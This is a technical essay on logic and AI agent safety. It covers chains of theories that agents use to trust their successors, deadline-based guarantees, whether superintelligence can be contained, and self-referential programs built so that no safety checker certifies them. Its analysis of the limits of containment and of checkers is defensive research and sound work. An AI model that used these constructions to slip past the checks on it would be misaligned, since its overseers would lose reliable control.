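- If we start from EA and add the 1-consistency of the theory reached so far, p − n times in a row, the result is 1-consistent.

Theory n can prove theory n+1 1-consistent because theory n+1 needs one fewer repetition. The number of repetitions never reaches zero, because EA proves for each particular n that p is larger than n. Since IΣ2 is sound, no such p exists and all these axioms are false. But Pakhomov and Walsh show that the axioms imply no false Π2 sentence, so the theories are 1-consistent.

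Replacing "a contradiction" with "a false Σ1 sentence" also works in Visser's construction. This gives theories that are all 1-consistent and that each prove the next fully sound. They have false theorems, as the theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong requires, but none of these is Σ1 or Π2. So Σ2, the level of L(n), is the lowest level at which every such chain must have false theorems.

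### Why no such chain exists for 2-consistency

The held buttons have already shown that no program can list a suitable chain for 2-consistency. Pakhomov and Walsh's proof does not use agents. Let X be the sentence "some program lists an infinite chain of theories containing EA, the first theory is 2-consistent, and each theory proves the next 2-consistent". They show that EA + X proves its own consistency:

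1. Reason in EA + X, and let T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on be a chain of the kind that X describes. Let E be the sentence "for every n, T(n+1) proves that T(n+2) is 2-consistent". E is true, and it is Π2 because it says that for every n there exists a certain proof.
2. T(0) is 2-consistent, so adding the true Π2 sentence E to it produces no contradiction.
3. T(0) + E proves that T(1) is 2-consistent and that every later theory in the chain proves the next one 2-consistent. It therefore proves X, with T(1), T(2), T(3) and so on as the example.
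4. T(0) + E is consistent, contains EA and proves X. So EA + X is consistent.

By Gödel's second theorem, EA + X is inconsistent, so X is false. Step 2 would fail for a chain of 1-consistent theories. Such a theory remains consistent when we add true Π1 sentences, but E is Π2 and may contradict the theory.

The definition of S(n) also shows where the difficulty arises. Suppose we replace "false Σ1 sentence" with "false Σ2 sentence" and "1-consistent" with "2-consistent". To use its axiom, S(n) might then have to prove a true sentence of the form "there exists an a such that D(a, b) holds for every b". Even with the right a, S(n) may be unable to prove the Π1 sentence "D(a, b) holds for every b".

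### Chains that no program can list

Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether a chain for 2-consistency could exist if the program that lists it could use an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer depends on how we specify the chain.

One way to specify a chain of theories is to give a single formula that defines which sentences are axioms of which theory. For 2-consistency, there is a chain in which "sentence k is an axiom of theory n" is a Π1 relation, so a program with the oracle could decide it, but there is no chain in which this relation is Σ1.

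Another way is to give a formula that names, for each n, a program that lists the axioms of theory n. Each theory must then prove that the formula names a program for the next theory, and that any program named for it lists a 2-consistent theory. Łełyk and Walsh find such a chain with a Π2 formula and prove that none exists with a Σ2 formula. It follows that even a program with the oracle could not find the right program for every n, although each theory in the chain has one.

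For every m ≥ 2, the same results hold for m-consistency, with Πₘ₋₁ and Σₘ₋₁ for the first way of specifying a chain and Πₘ and Σₘ for the second.

Łełyk and Walsh's positive results get around the difficulty with S(n) by making each theory's axioms depend on whether certain Σ2 sentences are true. For theory n, these are the Σ2 sentences that a fixed strong theory proves with proofs coded by numbers up to n. If they are all true, theory n has an axiom stating that the next theory in the chain is 2-consistent, whether or not theory n can prove those sentences.

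These chains do not help a line of agents that work without outside information. The first agent's code then determines every later agent and its theory, so a program can list all the theories by simulating the line.

Pakhomov and Walsh rule out infinite chains for Π¹₁ sentences, such as "on every input stream, p eventually stops asking for more resources". They show that there is no infinite sequence of theories containing ACA₀, even one that no program can list, in which every theory is sound for Π¹₁ sentences and proves that the next is too. ACA₀ is a theory of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers that has the same arithmetical theorems as PA.

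This result may also explain why the known chains look artificial. Walsh (2021) writes in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* that the theories that arise in practice, from weak arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, appear to fall into a single order of consistency strength without infinite descents. Nobody has proved this, because "natural theory" has no precise definition. Pakhomov and Walsh observe that when one theory proves another consistent, it can often also prove the other sound for Π¹₁ sentences, which is a stronger fact, and a chain in which each theory proves the next one sound in this sense must end. If the pattern holds, agents that give each successor a natural theory whose consistency they can prove will have only finitely many generations, even for Π1 goals.

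### Which goals a line of agents can pass on

To rely on its successor, an agent with goal G must prove that the successor's theory is sound for sentences "if b, then G", where b says that the successor takes a certain action. If G is Π2 and b is at most Σ2, these sentences are Π2. S(n) proves that S(n+1) is 1-consistent, and therefore that its Π2 theorems are true. So an agent that uses S(n) can rely on a successor that uses S(n+1) for any Π2 goal. Fallenstein draws this conclusion only for Π1 goals, and Pakhomov, Łełyk and Walsh do not discuss agents, but the Π2 case follows directly from their results. A person who relies on the whole line must assume that ZFC is 1-consistent, whereas Fallenstein's chain requires only that ZFC is consistent.

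The condition on b is weaker than for Π1 goals. It allows b to be a Π1 statement such as "the agent leaves the safeguard on forever".

For most Π2 goals, the first agent must also prove that its successor will do something. Suppose the goal is to answer every request. The first agent can give its successor a fallback, such as a simple server, and a proof in S(1) that the fallback answers every request. The successor searches for a better plan for a limited time and runs the fallback if it finds none. The first agent can then prove that the goal will be met, because the successor either runs the fallback or chooses another plan that S(1) proves will answer every request, and the Π2 theorems of S(1) are true.

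| Goal | What each agent proves about the next theory | Can a program list an infinite chain of theories that have this property? |
|---|---|---|
| Π1, such as never performing the forbidden action | It is consistent | Yes |
| Σ1 or Π2, such as answering every request | It is 1-consistent | Yes |
| Σ2 or Π3, such as eventually never asking for more resources | It is 2-consistent | No |

For goals in the last row, an agent might try to prove only that its successor's theory is sound for sentences about one particular goal. This works for some goals but not all. The goal "some agent holds its button down forever" is Σ2, and T(n) can prove a false sentence about it using only the soundness of T(n+1) for L(n+1). So no general method can exist for Π3 goals, even if the agents restrict their trust to the goal at hand.

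A finite line of successors is still possible if the first agent uses a theory that adds 2-consistency statements to PA several times over, and each successor uses a theory with one fewer of these statements.

### How long the agents may put off pressing

In the original button game with the theories S(n), agent n presses the button unless it finds, within its time limit, a proof in S(n) that a later agent will press it. By the same argument as before, S(n) proves that a later agent will press the button, because it proves that the Σ1 theorems of S(n+1) are true. S(n) is sound, so a later agent does press it. The proof in that agent's theory must therefore be too long for the agent to find in time.

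Agents are limited in how far they can bound the length of the proofs they need. Suppose a program can list a chain of 1-consistent theories T(n), each of which contains PA and proves that the next is 1-consistent. If PA proves that a program computing f always halts, then for infinitely many n, every proof in T(n) that T(n+1) is 1-consistent has more than f(n) symbols.

1. Suppose instead that, from some generation on, f(n) symbols are always enough. Let the agents from that generation on play the button game, with agent n checking all proofs of up to f(n) + n + C symbols.
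2. PA proves that every agent finishes its search. It therefore proves "for every n, if the Σ1 theorems of T(n+1) are true, then some agent later than n presses the button".
3. T(n) combines this fact with its proof that T(n+1) is 1-consistent. If C is large enough, the resulting proof that a later agent presses is within agent n's limit.
4. So every agent finds such a proof and nobody presses the button. T(n) has then proved a false Σ1 sentence, which is impossible because it is 1-consistent.

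The lengths of the shortest proofs are computable, since a program can search T(n) until it finds one. But PA cannot prove that this search succeeds for every n. So if the agents use these lengths as a common limit, they cannot prove with a single argument in PA that each later agent will reach a decision.

In the chain S(n), the long proofs appear when n codes a ZFC proof that some program halts, and that program runs for an extremely long time first. To use its axiom, S(n) has to confirm that the program halts, and following the run step by step may take far more symbols than the agent's limit allows. Under any ordinary coding, such n are enormous, and a routine check is enough for all smaller n. If the time limits allow this check, all the earlier agents find their proofs and don't press the button. The sentence "some agent presses the button" is then true, but the first press comes only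 after an astronomical number of generations.

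## Can a promise to act be restated as a Π1 guarantee?

The agents in the button game can wait for so many generations because "some agent presses the button" sets no deadline. Adding a deadline to a promise also changes its level. "p answers every request" is Π2, but

for every n, Answer(p, n, 100),

which says that p answers every request within 100 steps, is Π1. The number 100 has replaced "there exists a t", and a program can check any one request by running p for 100 steps. Pérez-Acle also limits the number of requests, which makes the guarantee decidable, although checking a bounded run can cost about as much as the run itself.

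Lamport notes in *Liveness* that even "this happens in less than a billion years" is a safety property, since a record of the first billion years would show a violation. Deadlines are therefore an exception to the rule that safety properties only forbid things, because a program that does nothing breaks a deadline as steps keep passing. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes this to an implicit "liveliness" of time, which shifts real-time properties towards safety in the usual classification.

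The same change works for a stop command. "After a stop command, p eventually halts" is Π2, because it says that for every input and every command there exists a step by which p has halted. With a limit of 50 steps it becomes the Π1 sentence

for every x and s, if the operator sends p a stop command at step s of its run on x, then p has halted within s + 50 steps.

The formula refers to the operator sending the command because, if it referred to p reading the command, a program that never reads its commands would satisfy it. This deadline for halting is also easier to enforce than a deadline for answering. An outside mechanism can halt p at step s + 50, but a mechanism that can only halt programs cannot make p answer a request on time.

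### Deadlines that depend on the request

Some requests need more time than others, so a deadline may have to be a function f(n) of the request. Let F be a program that computes f. There are two ways to write the guarantee:

- (A) For every n, y and s, if F outputs y on input n within s steps, then Answer(p, n, y).
- (B) For every n there exist y and s such that F outputs y on input n within s steps, and Answer(p, n, y).

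Sentence (A) is Π1 and (B) is Π2. They differ only when F fails to halt on some n. Then (B) is false, but (A) holds trivially for that n because its condition is never met. A theory that proves "F halts on every input" therefore proves that (A) and (B) are equivalent. For deadlines such as 100(n + 1) or 2ⁿ, even elementary arithmetic proves that F always halts, so the guarantee counts as Π1 in either form.

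For fast-growing deadlines, the claim that F always halts can be hard to prove. Reuben Goodstein described a well-known example in 1944. Write n as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, then replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and continue until the result is 0. This takes five rounds starting from 3, but starting from 4 the number of rounds has more than 121 million digits. Set theory proves that the process always reaches 0, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not. Suppose a server carries out this process on n before it answers request n, and let F compute how long that takes. PA proves (A) for this server but not (B).

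(A) can hold even for a program that never answers any request. Suppose F runs p on request n and, if p ever answers, outputs the number of steps p took. Then every program p satisfies (A), and "F halts on every input" restates the original promise. A deadline therefore lowers the level of a guarantee only if there is some independent reason to believe that the deadline always has a value.

### Reading a deadline off a proof

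Suppose PA proves that p answers every request, and let f(n) be the number of steps p takes to answer request n. Then f is *provably computable* in PA, which means that a program computes it and PA proves that it has exactly one value for every n. In 1952 Georg Kreisel determined which functions have this property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provably Computable Functions* describes them as the functions we can define by recursion along orderings shorter than an ordinal called ε₀.

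Such a recursion finds the value of f at a position in an ordering by computing an earlier position, finding the value of f there, and using it to work out the answer. This always ends, because the orderings have no infinite descents. The simplest ordering, of length ω, is the usual order of the whole numbers. A longer one ranks pairs (a, b) by a first and then by b, so one step down can lower a by 1 while raising b to a billion. The ordinal ε₀ is the limit of the lengths ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

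Weaker theories give smaller classes of functions. If the proof uses induction only for Σ1 formulas, f is primitive recursive, so a program can compute it using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. Logicians can then remove most of the proof's detours through lemmas and read off a bound for each "there exists". For full PA, the rewritten proofs are usually infinite, and extracting a bound takes more work. Blankertz and Weiermann (2017) prove Kreisel's theorem for readers who have taken only a first graduate course in logic.

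A successor that has proved a Π2 guarantee in PA could therefore hand over two things instead of the bare proof:

1. a definition of a deadline f by recursion along a particular ordering shorter than ε₀;
2. a proof of sentence (A), that p meets this deadline.

The first agent can inspect f and refuse the plan if the deadline is useless. If it accepts f, it relies on the successor's theory only for the Π1 sentence (A), so that theory only needs to be consistent. The agent must also trust that f has a value for every n. This is still a Π2 claim, but it concerns only f, and the agent can try to prove it in a theory it already trusts. The function f(n) = 2ⁿ clearly has a value for every n, but if f is defined by recursion along an ordering close to ε₀, the agent needs a reason to believe that the ordering has no infinite descent.

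The agent gains by trusting one deadline at a time, because trusting all the provably computable functions of PA at once would bring back the stronger assumption. If PA proves "there exists a t such that D(t)", then the function that searches for such a t is provably computable, and if it has a value, the theorem is true. So "every function that PA proves to have values does have them" is the 1-consistency of PA.

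Separating the deadline from the proof protects the agent against theories like W. W proves that a certain program answers every request, but the program never finishes its search for a contradiction in PA, so it meets no deadline. If the first agent accepts only primitive recursive deadlines, W cannot prove that the program meets one, because that theorem would be a false Π1 sentence and W, being consistent, proves none. However, the agent must not rely on W's proof that the deadline function f always has a value, because W also proves that the search always ends.

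A line of agents that fixes the deadline function f in advance has a Π1 goal and can use Fallenstein's chain, which requires only that ZFC is consistent. Deadlines also help with goals for which no suitable chain exists. "p eventually stops asking for more resources" is Σ2, but "p never asks for more resources after step 1,000,000" is Π1. Someone has to choose that number with little help from logic, because no program can in general find the step after which p stops asking. If a Π2 promise is true, however, a program can find out how long each answer takes by waiting for it.

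### Translating liveness into safety

Engineers who verify hardware and software also have reason to restate promises as prohibitions, because their tools for safety properties are faster and more numerous. The restatement can be exact for a system with finitely many states. If such a system can run forever without the promised event, it can also do so by returning to an earlier state and repeating the steps in between. Therefore, if every run of a system with N states eventually produces the event, every run produces it by a deadline of N steps.

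Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, consider adding a counter that runs up to N, but reject this because the check would always have to go through N steps. Their own construction adds two things to the system. One is a memory cell that may, at any one moment, store a copy of the current state. The other is a flag that records whether the promised event has happened. The new forbidden action is to return to the stored state while the flag is still off. The two systems correspond exactly:

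- If some run of the original system never produces the event, it must repeat a state. The new system can store that state on the first visit and return to it with the flag off.
- If the new system returns to the stored state with the flag off, the original system can go around the same loop forever without producing the event.

For example, a counter might cycle through 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the promise that it eventually reads −1. The new system stores 0 and returns to it four steps later, which shows that the promise is false.

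If the original system has N states, the new one has up to 2N(N + 1), so a million states can become about two trillion. Many promises also depend on a fairness assumption, such as that each task keeps getting a turn. Biere and colleagues add a flag for each assumption and count only the loops in which all the assumptions hold, but each flag can double the number of states. They tested the method on the protocol by which devices on a FireWire connection elect a leader. For two devices with two ports each, the translated problem needed 24 rounds of computation instead of 74, but took 4.19 seconds instead of 0.85. Later methods avoid building one large safety problem. For example, *Avoiding the Shoals*, by Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, uses a sequence of smaller safety checks.

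The loop test is no longer reliable when there are infinitely many states. A program that counts upwards forever and never presses a button never repeats a state, so the test misses the violation. Padon, Hoenicke and colleagues repair the test in *Reducing Liveness to Safety in First-Order Logic* (2018) by comparing only a finite part of each state. Their main example is a protocol in which threads (parts of a program that run side by side) take numbered tickets and wait for their turn to use a shared resource. New threads may appear at any time. The promise is that every waiting thread eventually gets its turn if every thread runs again and again.

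Suppose that some thread takes a ticket and then waits forever. The construction proceeds as follows:

1. When the thread has its ticket, a monitor makes a list of all the threads that have run so far and all the tickets issued so far. This list is finite.
2. From then on, the monitor looks only at the parts of the state that concern the list. These parts can take only finitely many forms, so in an endless run some form must recur, with every listed thread having run in between.
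3. The monitor raises an alarm if this happens.

Proving that the alarm never sounds therefore proves that the promise is kept. The alarm never sounds in the ticket protocol because the thread whose turn it is belongs to the list, and once that thread has run often enough, the protocol moves on to the next ticket. Padon and colleagues used this method and an extension of it to verify several protocols, including Stoppable Paxos, which lets a group of computers agree on a sequence of commands and then stop. They believe theirs was the first machine-checked proof that this protocol keeps making progress.

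The alarm may also sound in a system that keeps its promise, for example when the system needs an unpredictable number of further steps after the monitor has made its list. Some false alarms are unavoidable. If a mechanical translation produced a safe program exactly when the original program answers every request, it would give a Π1 formula for the set of programs that answer every request, and that set has no such formula. The gap between promises and safety is larger for the systems that Padon and colleagues consider, because deciding whether such a system keeps its promises under fairness assumptions is at least as hard as any Π¹₁ problem, while safety is arithmetical. The translation is exact if every instance of a system is finite, as with a protocol for N devices where N can be any number. "For every N, the protocol for N devices keeps its promise" is then a Π1 sentence.

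*Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (2026) gives a translation that is exact for infinite systems too, but it leads to a termination problem instead of a safety problem. It adds timers that predict how many steps remain until a given condition next holds. To prove the promise, the user supplies a rank that falls at every step of any run that would break it. For the ticket protocol, the rank is a list of four items, with earlier items taking priority:

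- the time until the unlucky thread starts its endless wait;
- the number of tickets ahead of it;
- whether any thread is using the resource;
- the time until the thread whose turn it is next runs.

An automatic solver checks that every step lowers the rank. The proof therefore splits in two, much as a witness function splits a Π2 guarantee. One part is a prohibition on steps that don't lower the rank, and the other is the claim that ranks cannot fall forever. But a timer can start at any whole number, so the proof covers every finite delay without a stated bound.

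### What a deadline costs

A program that does nothing satisfies every guarantee that only forbids actions. If a guarantee sets a deadline for acting, however, silence past the deadline is a violation that anyone with a clock can recognise. The newsletter Computer Things overlooks this when it states that an idle system satisfies all safety properties. Pérez-Acle proves that silence is never conclusive for an observer without a clock. For any rule about visible behaviour that permits some programs and forbids others, no algorithm can list exactly the programs that the rule treats the same way as the silent one, because a program that has been silent so far may still act.

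Everything useful that the guarantee requires therefore depends on the deadline. A deadline that is too short excludes programs that would have done better work with more time. Some requests, such as "prove this conjecture", may have no valid answer, in which case no program can meet any deadline. If the designers accept "no result found" as an answer, a program that always gives this reply meets every deadline but is hardly better than the program that does nothing. A mechanical test of quality helps where one exists. For instance, a program can check a proposed factor of a large number with one division, but no such test exists for good medical advice.

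Adding a deadline to a true promise can also make it false, or make it depend on extra assumptions. In the ticket protocol, a thread's wait is finite but has no fixed limit, because the fairness assumption doesn't limit how long another thread can go without running. Suppose also that every thread runs at least once in every K steps. A thread with j tickets ahead of it then waits at most (2j + 1)K steps, because each thread ahead needs up to K steps to enter and up to K to leave, and the waiting thread needs up to K to enter. This deadline is correct only if the real scheduler keeps to the limit K. Converting steps into seconds requires a further assumption about the machine's speed.

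If the deadline is too long, the guarantee is true but worthless, as with a server that answers within the time of a Goodstein sequence. People sometimes make the same complaint about promises without a deadline, since a program that eventually stops may take a billion years. Lamport replies that these promises are a useful compromise. An algorithm that never stops will not stop within a billion years either, so a failed liveness check reveals a real fault. Understanding why a check succeeds can also help an engineer judge whether the program is fast enough. Lamport thinks modelling the actual timing is not worth the effort in most applications.

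### Pressing the button by step 1,000

For a program without input, "p presses the button" is Σ1. But Press(p, 1000) has no unbounded quantifiers, so basic arithmetic proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false.

The deadline also removes the procrastination paradox. As before, there is one agent for each step, but each agent now presses the button unless it finds a proof that a later agent will press it *by step 1,000*. The agent at step 1,000 could refrain only if its theory proved that some agent after step 1,000 presses the button by step 1,000. Basic arithmetic refutes this, so a consistent theory does not prove it, and the agent presses the button. This holds even for agents with the theories in Visser's chain, which are consistent but not 1-consistent, although none of them press the button in the original game.

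The agents may well wait until the deadline to press. In Fallenstein's chain, each theory proves that all the later ones are consistent, so every agent before step 1,000 can prove that the last agent will press. If they all have time to find this proof, only the last agent will press, at step 1,000. Designers who want this to happen sooner have to set an earlier deadline.

A Π1 goal for an endless line of agents can require a button press in every block of 1,000 steps. Suppose each agent holds back only when it can prove that a later agent in the same block will press. The last agent in each block has no later agent to leave the task to, so if all the agents' theories are consistent, some agent presses in every block. The agents therefore press the button infinitely often.

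## Which true Π1 guarantees cannot be proved?

A gatekeeper that requires a safety proof in a consistent theory T never admits an unsafe program, but it rejects every safe program that has no such proof, and there are infinitely many of these. An algorithm can list the programs that T proves safe, but no algorithm can list exactly the safe programs, so some safe programs have no proof in T. If there were only finitely many, an algorithm could add them to the first list and so list exactly the safe programs, which is impossible.

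None of this shows that the safe programs whose safety T cannot prove include any that people want to run. For instance, the register that never reads 7 has a safety proof a few lines long.

### Does undecidability rule out containment?

No algorithm can decide, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, can receive a description of any program as input, and has at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it. The title of their 2021 journal article, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, is a much stronger claim than this conclusion.

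A machine R can meet the assumption by running whatever program it receives and letting that program use the harmful operation. R does harm on some inputs, such as a program that performs the operation immediately, so Safe(R) is false and basic arithmetic refutes it. The undecidable question is which *inputs* make R do harm. A second machine, R′, runs whatever program it receives inside an interpreter that has no harmful operation. R′ can still compute everything that R can, but a short proof shows that it never performs the operation. So a machine's ability to run any program does not make its safety unprovable. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same kind of isolation when they treat the simulated run inside HaltHarm as harmless.

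*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risks, makes a similar point by analogy with mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure proves or refutes every statement. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. It does not claim such a system would be easy to predict in practice, and it regards the unintended consequences of complex programs as a great potential source of risk.

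Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment with the search for "busy beavers", the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before they halt. They note that people believed about 40 five-state machines would run forever but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, finished a computer-checked proof that settled all of them. Some of the methods it used work for only a single machine, and there is still no method that works for every number of states.

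They also conclude that, at best, some positive error rate will remain when people decide whether a machine is harmful. This is right for a procedure that must answer "safe" or "harmful" for every program, but the errors can all be of one kind. A gatekeeper that admits only programs proved safe in a consistent theory rejects some safe programs but never admits a harmful one, as long as its formula for harm is right.

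### A program that looks for a proof of its own safety

For any consistent theory T, we can write a safe program q whose safety T does not prove. The program ignores its input and searches all the proofs in T for a proof of Safe(q). If it finds one, it performs the forbidden action. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result on self-reference, allows q to refer to its own code.

1. Suppose T proves Safe(q). Then q eventually finds the proof and performs the forbidden action, so Safe(q) is false.
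2. A consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence. So T does not prove Safe(q).
3. The search therefore never succeeds, q never performs the forbidden action, and q is safe.

Safe(q) is true exactly when T does not prove it. Gödel used a sentence with this property to prove his first incompleteness theorem. If T contains PA, then PA proves that Safe(q) is equivalent to Con(T), so the slightly stronger theory T + Con(T) proves that q is safe. People who rely on T's safety proofs because they believe T is consistent therefore have good reason to believe that q is safe, but a gatekeeper that requires proofs in T will reject q. T + Con(T) has the same problem with its own version of q.

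Pérez-Acle extends the argument to any checker that accepts finite evidence and never certifies an unsafe program, even if that evidence is not a proof in a theory. If the checker's code has n bits, there is a safe program of n + c bits that it never certifies, where the constant c does not depend on the checker. The program consists of the checker's code inside a fixed wrapper, which searches for a certificate of the program's own safety and does something forbidden if it finds one. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrapper added 938 to 949 characters. No checker certified the program written against it, and none of the programs did anything forbidden in 100,000 steps.

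A stronger checker with longer code may certify the old program, but it will fail to certify another program of about its own length. Such programs can be quite small. Stefan O'Rear, a programmer, built a Turing machine with 748 states that halts if and only if standard set theory is inconsistent. If set theory is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. Pérez-Acle's bound does not rule out proofs for programs longer than the checker, since a very long program may have a simple invariant.

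### Turing's completeness theorem

Adding Con(T) to T settles the safety of q. In 1939, Turing investigated whether adding consistency statements repeatedly could settle every Π1 sentence. The sequence starts with PA, and each new theory adds to the previous one the statement that the previous one is consistent. Stage ω combines the axioms of all these theories, and stage ω + 1 adds the statement that stage ω is consistent. Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a version of stage ω + 1 that proves it.

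A theory's consistency statement has different versions because it has to refer to a program that lists the theory's axioms. Two programs can list the same axioms even though PA cannot prove that they do. Turing's proof uses this fact, and a simplified form of the proof needs only one stage. Let "every n passes D" be a true Π1 sentence, and let L be a program that lists the axioms of PA one by one, testing D(n) before it lists the n-th axiom. If a test ever fails, L adds the axiom 0 = 1.

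1. Every number passes D, so no test fails and L lists exactly the axioms of PA.
2. PA proves that if some number fails D, then the theory listed by L is inconsistent.
3. So PA plus the axiom "the theory listed by L is consistent" proves that every number passes D.

The new axiom is true, because the theory listed by L is PA. But to know that L lists only the axioms of PA, we must already know that no test ever fails, which is the sentence we wanted to prove. Turing put the test into the description of the stages rather than into the list of axioms, but the effect is the same. Walsh quotes Turing's verdict that "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value." Turing's example was Fermat's last theorem, then an open problem, and a proof of this kind would in effect have assumed it.

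The recipe for L also works for a false sentence, but L then adds 0 = 1 at some point, which makes the new consistency axiom false. Deciding which of these axioms to add is therefore the same problem as deciding which Π1 sentences are true. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) points out that no single version can prove every true Π1 sentence, because it would be a consistent theory with mechanically listable axioms, and no such theory proves them all.

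In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved a similar result for all true sentences of arithmetic by adding axioms about soundness instead of consistency. Pakhomov and colleagues show that ω + 1 stages are enough for any true Π3 sentence, while some true Π2 sentences need more than ω. They consider Feferman's theorem a negative result because it means the number of stages does not measure how hard a sentence is to prove. For natural descriptions of the stages, the number does reflect a theory's strength.

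The ordinary sentence Con(PA) is more useful than the axiom about L. People can believe that PA is consistent for reasons that do not depend on the program they want to verify, such as their understanding of PA's axioms.

### Better guessers

An AI model can speed up a search by guessing which candidates to try first, while a mechanical checker tests each one. Undecidability already limits this method when the candidates are attacks on a program. Kang and Kim prove the same for any decidable check and any computable guesser, including a search for proofs:

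- If the search gives up after a number of attempts computed in advance, it fails on infinitely many sentences that do have proofs in T.
- If the search has no limit and tries every candidate sooner or later, it finds a proof of every theorem of T and runs forever on every other sentence.

A program that tries proofs in alphabetical order and a model trained on every proof ever written would therefore settle the same sentences in the end, and neither would find a proof of Safe(q) in T. The search order still matters in practice, because an alphabetical search would take far too long to reach even a proof of a few lines. A model might also propose a new axiom from which Safe(q) follows, but somebody has to judge whether the enlarged theory is consistent, and that theory would still have no proof of safety for some other safe programs.

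Kang and Kim note that a failed search does more harm in security than in mathematics. A mathematician who finds no proof loses only the time spent looking, but people who find no attack may keep relying on the system and are harmed when an attacker does find one.

### Runs with a time limit

Every true guarantee with a limit on the running time is provable, because basic arithmetic settles whether p performs the forbidden action on input 0 within K steps. Even for q, the theory T proves separately for each K that q does nothing forbidden within K steps, but it does not prove the single statement that this holds for all K.

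Running p for K steps may take far too long, so it would help to have a checker that reads the code and answers sooner. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do this for every program and always be right. Given a checker C and a limit K, let d be a program that does the following:

1. It runs C on its own code and the limit K.
2. If C answers "safe", d performs the forbidden action. If C answers "unsafe", d stops without doing anything.

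The answer "unsafe" is always wrong, because d then does nothing forbidden. The answer "safe" is wrong if it comes early enough for d to act within K steps. A checker that is always right must therefore answer "safe" too late for d to act. On standard models of a computer, this takes K steps, up to a constant factor that depends on the checker. The program d is short even when K is very large, since a limit of 2⁸⁰ steps takes only 81 bits to write down.

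The same argument applies to machines with finite memory. The safety of a machine with m bits of memory is decidable, but a checker that is correct for all such machines needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps in the worst case and at least about as much memory as the machines it checks.

Pérez-Acle tried the construction on eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run was right every time about the program written against it. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the run, one that looked for the forbidden operation in the code, and one that flipped a coin.

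A checker that may answer "don't know" can be much faster. For example, the invariant "the register is even" settles 2⁸⁰ steps of the register program as easily as 10. No one knows whether every bounded run has short evidence that it is safe or unsafe. Pérez-Acle points out that, if so, every problem solvable in exponential time would be in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence.

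### How often random programs are hard

Programs like q and d were designed to be hard to judge. Pérez-Acle's 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, give some idea of how ordinary programs compare. They could copy and compare numbers, count up and down, jump to another instruction, publish a value, stop, or perform the forbidden action. Each program ran for a fixed number of steps and counted as safe if it did not perform the forbidden action in that time.

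To measure the test's errors, Pérez-Acle needed to know which programs were safe. Whether a program was safe counted as known only if its run stopped, returned to an earlier configuration or met a proved criterion for cycling forever, or if its code was enough to decide it, for example because it contained no forbidden operation.

The 8-step test missed almost a third of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a 16-step test missed 2.9% of them and a 32-step test 0.2%. At every program length, at least half of the unsafe programs had misbehaved by step 6, and about 99% by step 21. The slowest one in the sample took 123 steps to misbehave. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions that use two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program among them misbehaved by step 6, and methods that answer only on conclusive evidence settled the safety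 of 98.2% of the programs.

These results fit CSER's remark that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. But the error rates leave out the programs that Pérez-Acle's methods could not settle, and any program whose safety is unprovable would be among those. The experiment therefore measures how late random programs misbehave, but does not directly estimate how many have an unprovable guarantee. Longer programs tended to misbehave later, and the step by which 99% of the unsafe ones had misbehaved rose from 3 at length 4 to 21 at length 24.

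### Programs written to have a proof

Replacing the forbidden action in q's code with an instruction to stop is enough to produce a provably safe program, because the new code contains no forbidden operation. The new program behaves exactly as q does, because q never finds the proof it searches for.

The program rewriting that Hamlen and colleagues propose does the same for any program p, provided that a check can recognise the forbidden action before it happens. So every safe program has a provably safe counterpart that behaves identically except for the time the checks take. It may still be impossible to prove that the two behave alike, because that claim is equivalent to Safe(p). For the Goldbach program, nobody knows whether the check will ever need to prevent the forbidden action.

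Kang and Kim recommend that developers build a system containing an agent so that its safety is proved before deployment, rather than building it first and looking for a proof later. Linux already does something similar for small programs that extend its kernel, the core of the operating system. Its verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so programmers have to write them in a form the verifier can check.

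#### seL4

A much larger example is seL4, an operating system kernel that controls which programs may use which parts of memory and hardware. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that the group finished proving in 2009 that the kernel's C code meets its specification. Later proofs show that the kernel stops applications from changing data without permission and, for some processors, that the compiled machine code matches the C code. The group has also proved upper limits on how long kernel operations take on one processor, and deadlines of this kind give Π1 guarantees. The proofs contain nearly a million lines, for about 10,000 lines of verified code.

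The developers of seL4 report that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. Over the same period, they found small defects in every kind of code the proofs do not cover, including the code that starts the kernel.

Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification as a way to contain superintelligence because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs. The proofs about seL4 do concern one carefully written program, but they cover whatever applications run on it, including hostile ones. The kernel only has to block access that an application has not been granted, which does not require predicting what the application will do.

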